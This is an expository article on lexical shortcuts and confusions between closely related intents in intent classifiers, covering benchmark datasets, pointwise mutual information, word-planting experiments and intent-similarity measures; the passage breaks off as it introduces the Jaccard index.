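# Lexical Shortcuts in Fine-Grained Intent Classification and Errors Between Closely Related Intents

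## Close intents, intent classifiers and lexical shortcuts

Intent classification is the step in which a chatbot, voice assistant or customer-service system decides what a message is for. The system has a fixed list of purposes, called intents, and a program called an intent classifier picks one for each message so that the system can give the right answer or take the right action. Atuhurra, Kamigaito and colleagues (2024) define the task this way in *Domain Adaptation in Intent Classification Systems*, and add that a message can also be out of scope, meaning it fits none of the listed intents.

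Close intents differ only by a small detail, and people express them in much the same vocabulary, whereas a request for a joke and a request for a bank transfer share hardly a word. Setting an alarm (set_alarm) and asking which alarms exist (query_alarm) are close intents. *Benchmarking Natural Language Understanding Services for building Conversational Agents* (Liu, Eshghi and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of requests to a home robot in which the words "set" and "alarm" are unreliable signs of set_alarm. The request "what alarms i have set" is a query that contains both words, though "alarm" is plural, while "wake me up at nine am on friday" sets an alarm and contains neither. "Remove the alarm set for ten pm" contains both and asks for a deletion. A classifier that relied on these two words to identify set_alarm would get all three wrong.

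*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) uses the same pair of intents as its example and picks out "check" as the word that should identify a query. "Check" distinguishes the two intents, whereas "alarm" is typical of both. Real queries do not always contain "check", as in "what alarms i have set". The word "what" helps somewhat, but it also begins many other questions. Identifying the intent therefore also depends on grammar, since "set" is a command in a request to set an alarm and a participle in this query.

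A popular explanation for errors between close intents is that classifiers rely on individual words that happen to occur with a label. This is plausible but not obviously true, and knowing how a classifier uses a word helps explain why.

### How a classifier gets from a message to a label

The standard design has two parts. A text encoder, usually a neural network that has already processed a large amount of ordinary text, turns the message into a list of numbers, h. On top of it sits a layer that holds, for every intent k, a list of weights wₖ and a constant bₖ. The score of intent k is

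zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose three intents have scores of 4, 3 and −2. Their probabilities are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.002, so the classifier picks the first. During training the right answer is known, and the cross-entropy loss for the example is −ln p(right answer), which is 0.31 if the first intent is right and 1.31 if the second is. Training repeats this calculation over the labelled examples, each time adjusting the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If training also adjusts the encoder's weights, it is called fine-tuning.

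Any feature of the message that makes the right label more probable on the training examples lowers this loss, regardless of which words produced the score. The choice between two intents a and b depends only on the difference in their scores, because ln(p(a)/p(b)) = z(a) − z(b). In the simplest kind of classifier, where h is just a count of the words in the message, "alarm" adds a fixed amount to the score of set_alarm and a fixed amount to that of query_alarm. Equal amounts cancel, so the word affects the choice only if the amounts differ, in which case it favours the same intent every time it appears. In a neural encoder, h depends on all the words and their order, so "set" can favour one intent at the start of a command and the other after "i have". Whether training produces that behaviour is an empirical question.

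Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, trained several classifiers on CLINC150, their dataset of 150 intents. A linear classifier that ignored word order got 91.0% of the supported requests right, while BERT, a neural encoder that learned from text with words removed, got 96.9% after fine-tuning. Vocabulary alone was therefore enough to identify the intent of about nine in ten supported requests, and it would be odd to call all use of it a shortcut.

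Three types of classifier matter here. The first is a fine-tuned encoder, such as BERT or its successors RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The second, a nearest-neighbour classifier, has no trained classification layer. It stores the encoder's output, or embedding, for every labelled example, finds the stored examples closest to a new message, and takes their label. It probably struggles with close intents, because two requests about the same card can have similar embeddings even when the customers want to know different things. The third type is a prompted language model, which receives the list of intents as text and writes its choice. The prompt in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), for example, restricts the model to a list of categories, shows it some example queries with their labels, and then gives the query to classify. Without the examples, such a model has seen no word–label pairs from the dataset,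 unless the dataset was in its original training text. This makes it a useful comparison for testing whether training examples teach other classifiers to rely on lexical shortcuts.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, tested several types of classifier on the same requests. On 616 requests from BANKING77, a dataset of banking questions, a fine-tuned DeBERTa scored 95.0%, a simple trained layer on fixed embeddings 93.7%, and the open language model Gemma-4-31B, prompted without labelled examples, 82.1%. On 600 requests from CLINC150, the three scored 95.3%, 94.8% and 94.2%. Descriptions of the intents seem to be nearly enough when the intents are far apart, but in banking the labelled examples supply something that the descriptions lack. That could be a real understanding of what customers mean, the conventions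 of whoever assigned the labels, or lexical shortcuts, and the 13-point gap is not enough to determine which.

Nearest-neighbour results vary considerably with the encoder. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, tested a small encoder on CLINC150 with out-of-scope messages included and got 75.1%, below the 80.9% of a classifier built on weighted word counts. El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026), in *The Embedder's Dilemma*, used much larger encoders. Their best nearest-neighbour classifier averaged 90.8% over eight classification tasks, against 85.2% for the best prompted model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the gap was wider on BANKING77. As they acknowledge, the comparison favoured the nearest-neighbour method, because it had the whole labelled training set, the language model had none of it, and some of the encoders had already been trained on similar data. Stronger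 language models have also appeared since.

### Three datasets

Most of the evidence on close intents comes from three public collections of English requests. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first of them and is the source of the sizes and average lengths below.

| Dataset | Requests | Intents | Domains | Average length |
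|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 13,083 | 77 | 1 | 12 words |
| CLINC150 | 23,700 | 150 | 10 | 8 words |
| HWU64 | 25,716 | 64 | 21 | 7 words |

BANKING77 consists of customer-service queries to an online bank. The London company PolyAI released it because earlier datasets spread coarse intents over many topics. The queries in BANKING77 are all about cards, transfers, top-ups and cash, so the intents fall into closely related groups. Casanueva and colleagues acknowledge that some intents partly overlap, such as reverted top-ups and failed top-ups, and warn that the meaning of individual words does not always lead to the right intent.

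In this dataset, card_arrival is for customers whose card has not come, and card_delivery_estimate is for those who want to know when it will. *A Pointer Network-based Approach for Joint Extraction and Detection* (2024) shows "Why haven't I received my new card yet?" with the label card_arrival. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (2024) shows "Can I choose when my card is delivered?" with the label card_delivery_estimate, and lists 17 candidate labels for it, including card_arrival. It is easy to invent a message with words typical of both intents, such as "You estimated delivery by Monday, so when will my card arrive?" A person might also hesitate between the two labels for that message.

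HWU64, the source of the alarm examples, is a collection of requests to a home robot. Liu and colleagues chose the intents in advance and paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to type what they would say in a given situation. The intents fall into small groups around one object, such as setting, querying and removing an alarm, or brightening, dimming and switching off a light, so close intents tend to share a noun and differ in the action. For their own tests, Liu and colleagues used a subset of 11,036 requests, with at most about 190 per intent.

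The company Clinc, which built CLINC150, also used paid crowd workers. It first asked them for open-ended questions to an assistant, sorted these into intents by hand, and then collected rephrasings and responses to scenarios. Each of the ten domains has 15 intents, and each intent has 100 requests for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. A further 1,200 requests are out of scope. CLINC150 is the easiest of the three datasets for a fine-tuned BERT, even though it has the most intents. Its intents are spread across domains, and a request about rice in the refrigerator resembles few intents outside the kitchen domain. In tests by Casanueva and colleagues with all the training data, BERT scored 96.9% on CLINC150, 93.7% on BANKING77 and 92.1% on HWU64.

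The best scores on BANKING77 and CLINC150 are now high. Song, Naseem and Yuan (2026), in *DeepOpen*, report 94.12% on the full BANKING77 test set, from the best of three training runs, and 98.02% on the supported intents of CLINC150, from four encoders combined. Neither is a record. Their own comparison, from October 2026, has an earlier system called SPACE-3 at 94.94% on BANKING77 and another, TOATOD-small, at 98.45% on CLINC150. Copying between training and test data is not what holds these numbers up: *Risk-Calibrated Intent Routing for Conversational AI via Signed Lexical Evidence* (2026) found only seven test requests in BANKING77 and two in CLINC150 that repeat a training text. Progress has been slow, though. Casanueva and colleagues already had 93.66% and 97.16% in 2020, which leaves about 1.3 points of improvement on each dataset in six years. (Some of BANKING77's labels are wrong,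 so 100% is not the real ceiling.)

An average like this is a poor measure of how well a classifier separates close intents. The test set has 3,080 requests, about 40 per intent, and the 94.12% run got 181 of them wrong. If those errors were spread evenly, each intent would have two or three, which few customers would notice. If they all fell within ten pairs of close intents, the classifier would get nearly a quarter of the requests for those twenty intents wrong and make no errors on the other 57. A classifier that chose at random between card_arrival and card_delivery_estimate, but was otherwise unchanged, would get about 40 of their 80 requests wrong. This would lower overall accuracy by at most 1.3 points, which is as much as six years of research has added.

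Liu and colleagues' results on HWU64 show real unevenness of this kind. They tested four commercial and open-source services in 2018, and IBM's Watson was the best at recognising intents, averaging 0.88 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. In the one test split they break down by intent, Watson recognised all 19 alarm queries and 17 of the 19 requests to set an alarm, but only 10 of 19 calendar queries and 7 of 19 requests in a catch-all intent for quirky remarks. These are small numbers, and the breakdown doesn't show which intents the missed requests were assigned to. Still, all four services recognised at least 17 of the 19 requests for each alarm intent, so a pair like this one, a common example of close intents, can share keywords and still be easy to classify.

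### What counts as a lexical shortcut

A lexical shortcut is a word or phrase that a classifier uses to predict a label because the two occurred together in training, even though the word or phrase is not enough to tell which intent is meant. The definition needs this last condition because every classifier relies on words associated with a label in training, and usually it should. Whether a particular word is a shortcut depends on how it became associated with the label, and there are three cases.

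In the first case, the word is part of what the intent means. *RuleChef* (2026) gives BANKING77's exchange_rate as an example of an intent that is easy to detect with keywords, and beneficiary_not_allowed as a harder one. Someone who asks what the exchange rate is will probably say "exchange rate", so a classifier that relies on the phrase is not using a shortcut.

In the second case, the word is typical of several close intents. Casanueva and colleagues give two requests that share the phrase "lost card". "Could you assist me in finding my lost card?" comes from a customer whose card is missing. "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?" comes from one who has it back and wants to link it to the account again. "Lost card" is good evidence because it rules out most of the 77 intents, but it doesn't distinguish between these two. It becomes a shortcut when the classifier uses it to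 tell them apart anyway, for instance because it was more frequent in the training examples of one intent than of the other.

The third case is a word tied to a label by an accident of data collection. Liu and colleagues asked their workers "How would you ask your PDA to schedule a meeting with someone?", and they quote an answer to a different calendar question that begins with "PDA". Few people address a home robot that way unprompted. If the questions for one intent used the term and those for its neighbour did not, "PDA" would predict the label although it has nothing to do with what the user wants. This example illustrates the mechanism and does not rely on a count of "PDA" in HWU64. Personal turns of phrase can have the same effect. To guard against this, Larson and colleagues kept all of a worker's requests in the same part of the CLINC150 data, so that a classifier gains nothing at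 test time from learning one person's habits. Such accidents are more likely in few-shot training, which uses only a handful of labelled examples per intent. With ten examples, a word that two people happened to use appears in a fifth of them.

The boundaries depend on the list of intents. BANKING77 also has an intent for a wrong exchange rate on a card payment and another for a wrong rate on a cash withdrawal. "Exchange rate" is part of the meaning of all three intents, so it distinguishes them from the other 74 but is a second-case phrase among the three. Similarly, "set" is central to the meaning of set_alarm but also appears in requests to check or delete alarms.

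Researchers often loosely call both the second and third cases "spurious", but the two need different fixes. Teaching a classifier to ignore "PDA" should do no harm, but teaching it to ignore "lost card" would discard the evidence that narrowed the choice to two candidates. In that case, the classifier should instead be trained to give more weight to the distinguishing words, "found" and "still able to use it".

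The definition also requires fairly strong evidence. Counting words in the training data can show that a word and a label occurred together, but not that the classifier uses the word. Showing that requires either an attribution score, which estimates how much one word contributed to a prediction, or an experiment that changes the word while preserving the meaning. Ordinary test accuracy shows neither, since the test requests usually come from the same source as the training requests and share their accidental patterns. Someone also has to read the intent definitions to determine whether the word settles the intent. If the definitions overlap, or the message about the Monday delivery is ambiguous, a classifier can make the error without using a shortcut.

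## How a word becomes a shortcut: counts and planted-word experiments

A lexical shortcut starts when a word occurs more often with one label than with another in the training data. Some researchers look for these imbalances by counting words in existing datasets. Others plant a word in the training data and measure how much a classifier learns to rely on it. Most of this work concerns tasks with two to five labels, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative, so applying it to 77 intents takes some care.

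### Pointwise mutual information

The usual measure of how strongly a word goes with a label is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For a word w and a label y,

PMI(w, y) = log₂ [ p(y | w) / p(y) ]

Here p(y) is the label's share of all training examples, and p(y | w) is its share of the examples that contain the word. PMI is zero when the two shares are equal. A PMI of one bit means the label is twice as common among examples with the word as in the whole training set, two bits means four times as common, and a negative value means it is rarer.

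This example uses two intents from BANKING77, but the counts are invented. Suppose a dataset has 77 intents with 100 examples each. "Arrive", in any form, occurs in 60 examples of card_arrival, 50 of card_delivery_estimate and 10 of all the other intents together. Half of the 120 examples with "arrive" are card_arrival, so the PMI between the word and that intent is log₂(0.5 × 77), or about 5.3 bits. For card_delivery_estimate it is about 5.0 bits.

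Both values are high, because "arrive" narrows 77 intents down to two. It does very little to separate those two from each other. What matters there is the difference between the PMIs, and when the intents have equal numbers of examples, this is just the logarithm of the ratio of the counts. For "arrive" it is log₂(60/50), or 0.26 bits in favour of card_arrival. Two more invented words have a much larger effect on this choice:

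| Word | Examples of card_arrival | Examples of card_delivery_estimate | Evidence for card_arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| arrive | 60 | 50 | +0.26 bits |
| please | 12 | 3 | +2 bits |
| how long | 5 | 20 | −2 bits |

It makes sense for "how long" to be associated with card_delivery_estimate, since people who want to know when a card will come often ask it that way. The meaning of card_arrival doesn't explain its association with "please". Perhaps one person who often writes "please" wrote several of the card_arrival examples.

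Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that adds up evidence of this kind, treating words as independent of each other within each intent. If it considers only the words present in a message, and "until" and "it" are equally common in both intents, the sum for "How long until it arrives, please?" is 0.26 + 2 − 2 = 0.26 bits. The classifier therefore wrongly chooses card_arrival, with a probability of 55%, when the customer is asking for an estimate. Without "please", the sum is −1.74 bits and the classifier correctly chooses card_delivery_estimate, with a probability of 77%.

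A list of the words with the highest PMI for card_arrival would do little to reveal this error. If 385 of the 7,700 examples contain "please", its PMI with card_arrival is only 1.3 bits, compared with 5.3 bits for "arrive". Yet "please" has nearly eight times as much influence as "arrive" on the choice between the two close intents.

Such imbalances can arise by chance. If "please" were equally common in both intents, 15 occurrences would still split 12 to 3 or more unevenly about 3.5% of the time. A pair of intents with 30 such words would have about one split this uneven on average, and 77 intents form 2,926 pairs, though only some are closely related.

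Naive Bayes probably exaggerates the danger, because it sets each word's weight directly from the counts. A classifier trained with cross-entropy loss adjusts all its weights together. If other words already identify the 12 polite card_arrival examples, "please" can lower the loss only slightly, so it will get less weight, though it will still tend to get some.

### Testing the counts for significance

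PMI ignores how often a word occurs. A word that appears once in the whole invented dataset, in a card_arrival example, has a PMI of log₂ 77, or 6.3 bits, which is higher than that of "arrive". Researchers have usually dealt with this by ignoring words below some arbitrary frequency. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a statistical test instead. For a word that occurs n times, it compares p̂, the observed share of those occurrences with a given label, with p₀, the share expected if the word carried no information:

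z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

p₀ is 1/2 with two balanced labels and 1/3 with three. The result is how many standard errors the word is from an even spread across the labels, so a slight imbalance in a very common word can give a larger result than an extreme imbalance in a rare word.

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They found many more imbalanced words than earlier lists based on PMI, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "there". To check whether a classifier had picked these up, they took the 50 words with the highest z-scores and the 50 with the lowest for each label, and gave each word on its own to ALBERT, a relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI. On average, the high-scoring words raised the probability of their label by 14.7 percentage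 points for "follows", 12.5 for "contradicts" and 7.9 for "neither", compared with the low-scoring words. The difference was only 2.2 points for a RoBERTa model on RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, probably because there was less data to learn from. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a single word is a strange input, and the classifier may treat the same word differently inside a sentence.

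The test makes the strong assumption that no single word should predict a label at all. Gardner and colleagues give the example of "amazing" in film reviews. It usually goes with praise, but a reviewer can negate it or use it sarcastically, and a competent reader takes the context into account. They therefore count every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. They also show that collecting more data from the same source doesn't help. Suppose the people writing examples discard a fraction r of those in which a word appears with the "wrong" one of two labels. The share of the word's remaining examples that have the other label then rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds if r is one half. A larger dataset doesn't change this share and only makes the correlation easier to detect.

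*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) states the assumption that, for any number of labels, each label should be equally probable given any word. This is wrong for intents, because most content words in a banking request name the thing the customer is asking about and so legitimately favour a few intents. With 77 intents, the assumption would require "arrive" to be as common in questions about exchange rates as in questions about missing cards.

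In the invented dataset, the test would flag the useful word, "arrive", and miss the shortcut, "please". With p₀ = 1/77, "arrive" has a z-score of 47 for card_arrival, while "please" has 3.2. The cut-off that Gardner and colleagues used for SNLI, which corrects for testing 28,000 words, is about 5. Even for a vocabulary of 2,000 words, it would be about 4.4.

Counting only the examples of the two close intents and setting p₀ to 1/2 partly fixes the problem. "Arrive" drops to a harmless 0.95. But "please" scores 2.3 and "how long" scores 3.0 in the other direction, so "how long" looks more suspicious even though it should decide between the intents and "please" should not. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the counts don't measure whether a word is relevant to the intent.

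Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, made a more general version of this point in reply to Gardner and colleagues. If reviewers tend to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive reviews. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. Eisenstein argues that the harmful correlations are those with words like "pizza", which can be replaced without changing the correct label. These correlations are likely to fail in other data, because other reviewers may dislike pizza but are unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult.

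Eisenstein also used a small artificial grammar to work out when word–label correlations would disappear. They would do so only if people criticised pizza as often as they praised it and negated exactly half of their sentences, in both positive and negative reviews. Neither "delicious" nor "isn't" would then predict the label alone, although changing either would reverse the meaning of the sentence. The lack of a correlation therefore doesn't show that a word is irrelevant. Real language will almost never be that balanced, so a correlation is also poor evidence that a word is a shortcut. Identifying shortcuts requires someone who knows the task. "Please" is easy to classify because deleting it from a request never changes which banking intent is right, while changing "how long until" to "why hasn't" often does.

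Even if a word is irrelevant to the intent, a classifier may not use it. *UNMASK* (2026) tests whether it does by applying a z-test to predictions instead of labels. It takes the examples that contain a suspect word but do not have the associated label, and tests whether the classifier predicts that label more often for them than for examples without the word. For "please", this would mean checking whether the classifier assigns card_arrival to polite requests for a delivery estimate more often than to blunt ones. The approach is sound but needs a lot of data. The invented dataset has only three polite requests for an estimate, and a fine-tuned classifier may have memorised all three.

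### Planting a word in the training data

Researchers can avoid the shortage of natural examples by planting a shortcut themselves. They insert a word into training examples so that it goes with one label, train a classifier, and test it on examples where the word appears with a different label. Since they know the word is irrelevant, any loss of accuracy measures how much the classifier relies on it.

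Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews. Their training set had 24,862 short extracts, half positive and half negative. In each run they put one actor's name into some of the positive reviews and another's into some of the negative ones, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to tell positive from negative. They repeated this with four pairs of actors at each of five frequencies of the planted names. The table shows the average accuracy on negative test reviews, first with the actor's name originally in the review and then with the name planted in positive training reviews.

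| Share of training reviews with the name | Approximate number | Accuracy with original actor | Accuracy with misleading actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 | 75.5% | 74.8% |
| 0.03% | 7 | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| 0.1% | 24 | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| 0.3% | 72 | 69.9% | 33.4% |
| 1% | 240 | 76.8% | 3.6% |

The name has a negligible effect at seven reviews, but at 240 it overrides nearly everything else in the text. Between those frequencies, the effect depends heavily on the name. At 24 reviews, accuracy fell by 16 points for Morgan Freeman and 15 for Cate Blanchett, but by less than one point for Meryl Streep and Tom Hanks. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of this gap, because each pair of actors had only one run at each frequency.

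In these runs each name appeared with only one label, which is rare for a real word. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore also varied purity, their term for the share of a name's occurrences that have its usual label. At a frequency of 0.1% and a purity of 80%, the misleading name still lowered accuracy by 4 points, averaged over positive and negative reviews. In the invented example, "please" also has a purity of 80%, since 12 of its 15 occurrences in the two close intents are in card_arrival.

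They also traced how the name affected the prediction inside GPT-2, by copying internal signals from the model's run on a review with a misleading name into its run on the same review with a random name. Much of the effect ran along a short path, in which the first layer retrieved information about the name and a few components in the last layers passed it to the position where the label is predicted. In positive reviews, the misleading name lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 63.5%. Copying only the signals on this path lowered it to 72.1%, which is more than half of the full effect. So a neural classifier can interpret a word in context, but it can also learn to treat a word much as a word-counting classifier would, as a nearly fixed push towards a label.

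A weaker association in many more examples can also lower accuracy a lot. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) inserted "honestly" into one- to five-star Yelp reviews. The word appeared in none of the one-star reviews, 25% of the two-star reviews, and so on up to 100% of the five-star reviews. If the five ratings are equally common, its PMI with five stars is only one bit. BERT then got 63.4% of test reviews right when they followed the same pattern, and 36.4% when the pattern was reversed, with "honestly" most common in the worst reviews. In a second dataset, with four emotions as labels, reversing the pattern lowered accuracy from 91.4% to 20.3%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

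Zhou and colleagues also weakened the pattern by reducing all the insertion rates in the Yelp training data by a fifth. The attribution score of "honestly" for the five-star rating fell from 1.58 to 0.53, so the classifier's reliance on the word fell much faster than the word's frequency. Replacing "honestly" with a random choice from 15 expressions of similar meaning, such as "frankly speaking", helped less. BERT still lost 19 points on Yelp when they reversed the pattern, compared with 27 for the single word. The classifier may have learned each expression separately or recognised what they have in common. Either way, a check that counts one word at a time would underestimate the problem.

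Larger models were often, but not always, less affected. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama language models on the same data and measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. With "honestly" in the Yelp reviews, reversing the pattern lowered macro F1 by 0.31 for BERT, 0.04 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 0.10 for Llama 3 and 0.56 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. In the emotion data, the larger Llama 2 was the least affected of the four. These models learned the pattern through fine-tuning, so the result doesn't apply to a language model that only receives a list of intents in its prompt.

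### Shortcuts made of several words

Balancing single words would not remove every shortcut, even if it were desirable. Schwartz and Stanovsky give the example of a training set with four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A classifier can still memorise the pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will get "not very good" wrong. Balancing pairs as well would leave the same problem with triples, and balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave the classifier nothing to learn from.

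Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested whether classifiers learn such combinations in practice. Their main aim was to evaluate attribution methods such as LIME and integrated gradients, for which they needed classifiers with known shortcuts. They used two sentiment datasets and one of toxic comments, each with two labels, and planted three kinds of shortcut:

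- One made-up word determines the label.
- A made-up word determines the label, but only if a second made-up word is also present.
- Two made-up words are both present, and the label depends on which comes first.

For each kind, they enlarged the training data by 20% with examples that followed the rule, so about one training example in six contained the full shortcut. For the two-word rules, they also scattered single made-up words among the original examples, where the words did not predict the label. BERT and the LSTM, an older type of neural network, learned all three kinds almost perfectly. Their lowest accuracy was 99.7% on test sets where only the rule predicted the label, compared with 50% for the same networks trained without the planted examples. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets dropped by at most 0.6 points on average, so someone looking only at that number would hardly have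 noticed the shortcuts.

This result is encouraging for close intents. A network that can learn a rule about the order of two words should also be able to tell apart the two uses of "set" in the alarm requests, provided that using context improves its predictions on the training data. However, Bastings and colleagues' rules had no exceptions and appeared in thousands of examples, which is much clearer evidence than 100 requests per intent can provide.

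How well the rest of the text predicts the label also matters. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) changed a fifth of the training labels at random, then planted a word that agreed with the label in 70% of one half of the training data and 90% of the other. They trained only the layer on top of a fixed DistilBERT encoder. When the word pointed to the wrong label in every test example, accuracy fell from about 81% to 11.7% on book reviews (two labels), 14.7% on film descriptions (two labels) and 41.7% on news articles (four labels). Changing more labels made the classifier rely more on the planted word.

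This suggests that wrong labels and lexical shortcuts can reinforce each other, even though they look like rival explanations for errors. The effect is stronger here than it would usually be because Grunenwald and colleagues inserted the word after changing the labels, so it matched the wrong labels as well as the right ones. Mistakes in an intent dataset would reinforce a shortcut in this way only if they tended to occur with particular words, which could happen if annotators assigned labels by keyword.

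### Predicting a label from stop words

Planted-word experiments show what a classifier can learn from an artificial imbalance. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks* (2022), Liusie, Raina and colleagues tested whether natural text contains such imbalances. They removed everything except stop words, which are very common words such as "and", "of" and "the", and shuffled the words that remained. They then fine-tuned BERT on the shuffled stop words in six tasks, each with two balanced labels, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

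| Task | Full text | Stop words only |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 94.2% | 68.7% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 85.2% | 60.5% |
| Emotions in tweets | 98.4% | 57.8% |
| SST film reviews | 92.4% | 60.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.6% | 77.3% |
| BoolQ yes/no questions | 66.9% | 63.1% |

Stop words alone were enough to beat guessing in every task. A method much like naive Bayes, which only compared how often each stop word occurred with each label, did nearly as well in most tasks. The problem was particularly bad in BoolQ, where the classifier has to answer a question about a passage. Most of BERT's improvement over guessing there could be achieved with a shuffled list of words like "the" and "is".

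There is weaker evidence that a classifier relies on stop words when it sees the full text. Liusie and colleagues took the BERT model they had trained on complete IMDB reviews and tested it on shuffled stop words. It got 57.7% right, compared with 68.7% for the model trained on stop words. A network of the same design without pretraining got 60.0%. When they compared predictions on tweets with the stop-word pattern of the film reviews, they found a clear bias in the network without pretraining and only a mild one in BERT. Pretraining seems to make a classifier less dependent on such patterns, which is encouraging for the fine-tuned encoders used in intent classification.

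Research on sentence pairs has found similar clues in just one sentence of the pair. *Competency Problems* cites earlier work on SNLI in which single words in the second sentence, such as "cat" and "sleeping", gave away the label. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a small ELECTRA model trained on the second sentence alone got 61.6% right, compared with 89.4% for the full pair and 33.3% for guessing among the three labels.

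Neither experiment transfers directly to intents. A customer's request has no second half that should be useless on its own, and stop words are not reliably irrelevant. The standard list that Liusie and colleagues used includes "not" and "very", which affect sentiment, and also "what", "when", "why" and "how". These question words often separate a request for a delivery estimate from a complaint about a missing card, so a classifier that could distinguish the two from stop words alone might be using the right evidence. Length also matters, because a film review can contain hundreds of stop words whose slight imbalances add up, while a BANKING77 request averages 12 words.

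### From sentiment to intents

The same mechanism should apply to intent classification, because the training loss has the same form whatever the number of labels. Once the classifier has used "arrive" to rule out most of the 77 intents, it faces something close to a two-label task, and a word associated with one label by accident can change the prediction, as it does in film reviews.

The numbers are harder to apply to intent classification. In Eshuijs and colleagues' experiment, a name that appeared in 1% of the training reviews, or about 2% of those with its label, was enough to dominate the classifier's predictions. In an intent with 100 examples, many irrelevant words will appear in more than 2% of them. But 2% of 100 is two examples, and two reviews had no visible effect on GPT-2. Since the size of the training set stayed the same throughout, the experiment can't show whether the effect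 depends on the share of examples or the number. Intent datasets are full of potential shortcuts if the share matters, but few accidental words would have much effect if the number does, as BANKING77 has only about 130 training examples per intent.

Planted words are also irrelevant in every example, whereas a phrase such as "lost card" is useful unless the classifier gives it too much weight. The experiments are therefore better evidence about accidents of data collection than about words that several close intents share.

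One experiment is closer to the case of closely related intents because it compares similar and dissimilar labels. Grunenwald and colleagues used short biographies in which the classifier chose between two professions, one typical of men and the other of women. In the training data, gender matched the typical pattern 99% of the time in one half and 80% in the other, again with some labels changed at random. The test data reversed the pattern. Accuracy averaged 28.3%, well below guessing, for the five pairs of professions closest in meaning, and 58.4% for the five most distant pairs. They attribute this to similar professions leaving fewer other clues in the text, which makes gender the easiest way to tell them apart.

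If the same holds for intents, lexical shortcuts should do the most harm when the intents are close. The evidence is still thin, because there were only ten pairs and the accuracies of close and distant pairs overlap. Accuracy was 41.9% for chiropractors and nurses, a close pair, and 39.8% for rappers and psychologists, a distant one. The closest pair, attorneys and paralegals, had the lowest accuracy, at 8.4%. Even a training method designed to suppress the gender clue only raised this to 47.1%, which is no better than guessing. The shortcut was certainly misleading the classifier on that pair, but suppressing it did not give the classifier a better way to tell the two occupations apart.

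## Measures of how similar two intents are and how hard they are to tell apart

To test whether shortcuts do more harm between close intents than between distant ones, researchers need a way to measure closeness. Some measures compare the meanings of two intents, some compare their vocabulary, and others track how often a classifier confuses them. To find out whether shared words cause confusion, researchers have to measure the words and the confusion separately. *Evolutionary Data Measures* (2018), for instance, uses the term "class interference" both for the features that four-star and five-star reviews share and for the confusion between them.

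### Similarity of meaning

The usual method is to run every example of an intent through a sentence encoder and average the embeddings. If μ(a) and μ(b) are the averages for two intents, their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = μ(a) · μ(b) / (‖μ(a)‖ ‖μ(b)‖)

A value of 1 means the averages point in the same direction, and a value near 0 usually means the requests are largely unrelated.

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* applies this to every pair of intents in the three main datasets and shows the results as heatmaps, where darker squares mark more similar pairs. BANKING77 and HWU64 contain clusters of very similar intents, while the intents in CLINC150 are further apart and more evenly spread. This is consistent with how the datasets were designed and with CLINC150 being the easiest of the three for BERT.

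The same work attributes the errors within these clusters to spurious token co-occurrence, but the heatmaps are not evidence for that. A square would be just as dark if the two intents' definitions overlapped, or if the intents meant nearly the same thing but shared few words.

Averaging each intent's embeddings can also make two intents look more alike than they are. Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions. Half the requests for one intent are at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), while every request for a second intent is at (0.7, 0.7). The averages have a cosine similarity of 1, but a nearest-neighbour classifier would separate the two intents perfectly. An intent that covers two different kinds of request could have embeddings split like this.

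The choice of encoder also matters, because its similarity scores may have little to do with which labels a classifier confuses. *DRAGON* (2026) tests this on a classifier that assigns topics to software repositories, using embeddings of the topic names alone. "Front end" and "back end" have a similarity of 0.76. "Video game development" and "game" have a similarity of only 0.48, although the classifier predicted "game" instead of "video game development" 487 times. Across the 30 most frequent labels, the correlation between similarity and the number of confusions was 0.34, so similarity accounts for about 12% of the variation. Averaged embeddings of real requests would probably predict confusions better than embeddings of label names.

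### Similarity of vocabulary

Keyword overlap is the share of important words that two intents have in common. A common way to calculate it is the Jaccard index, the number of shared words divided by the number of different words in the two lists together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here are two short, invented lists:

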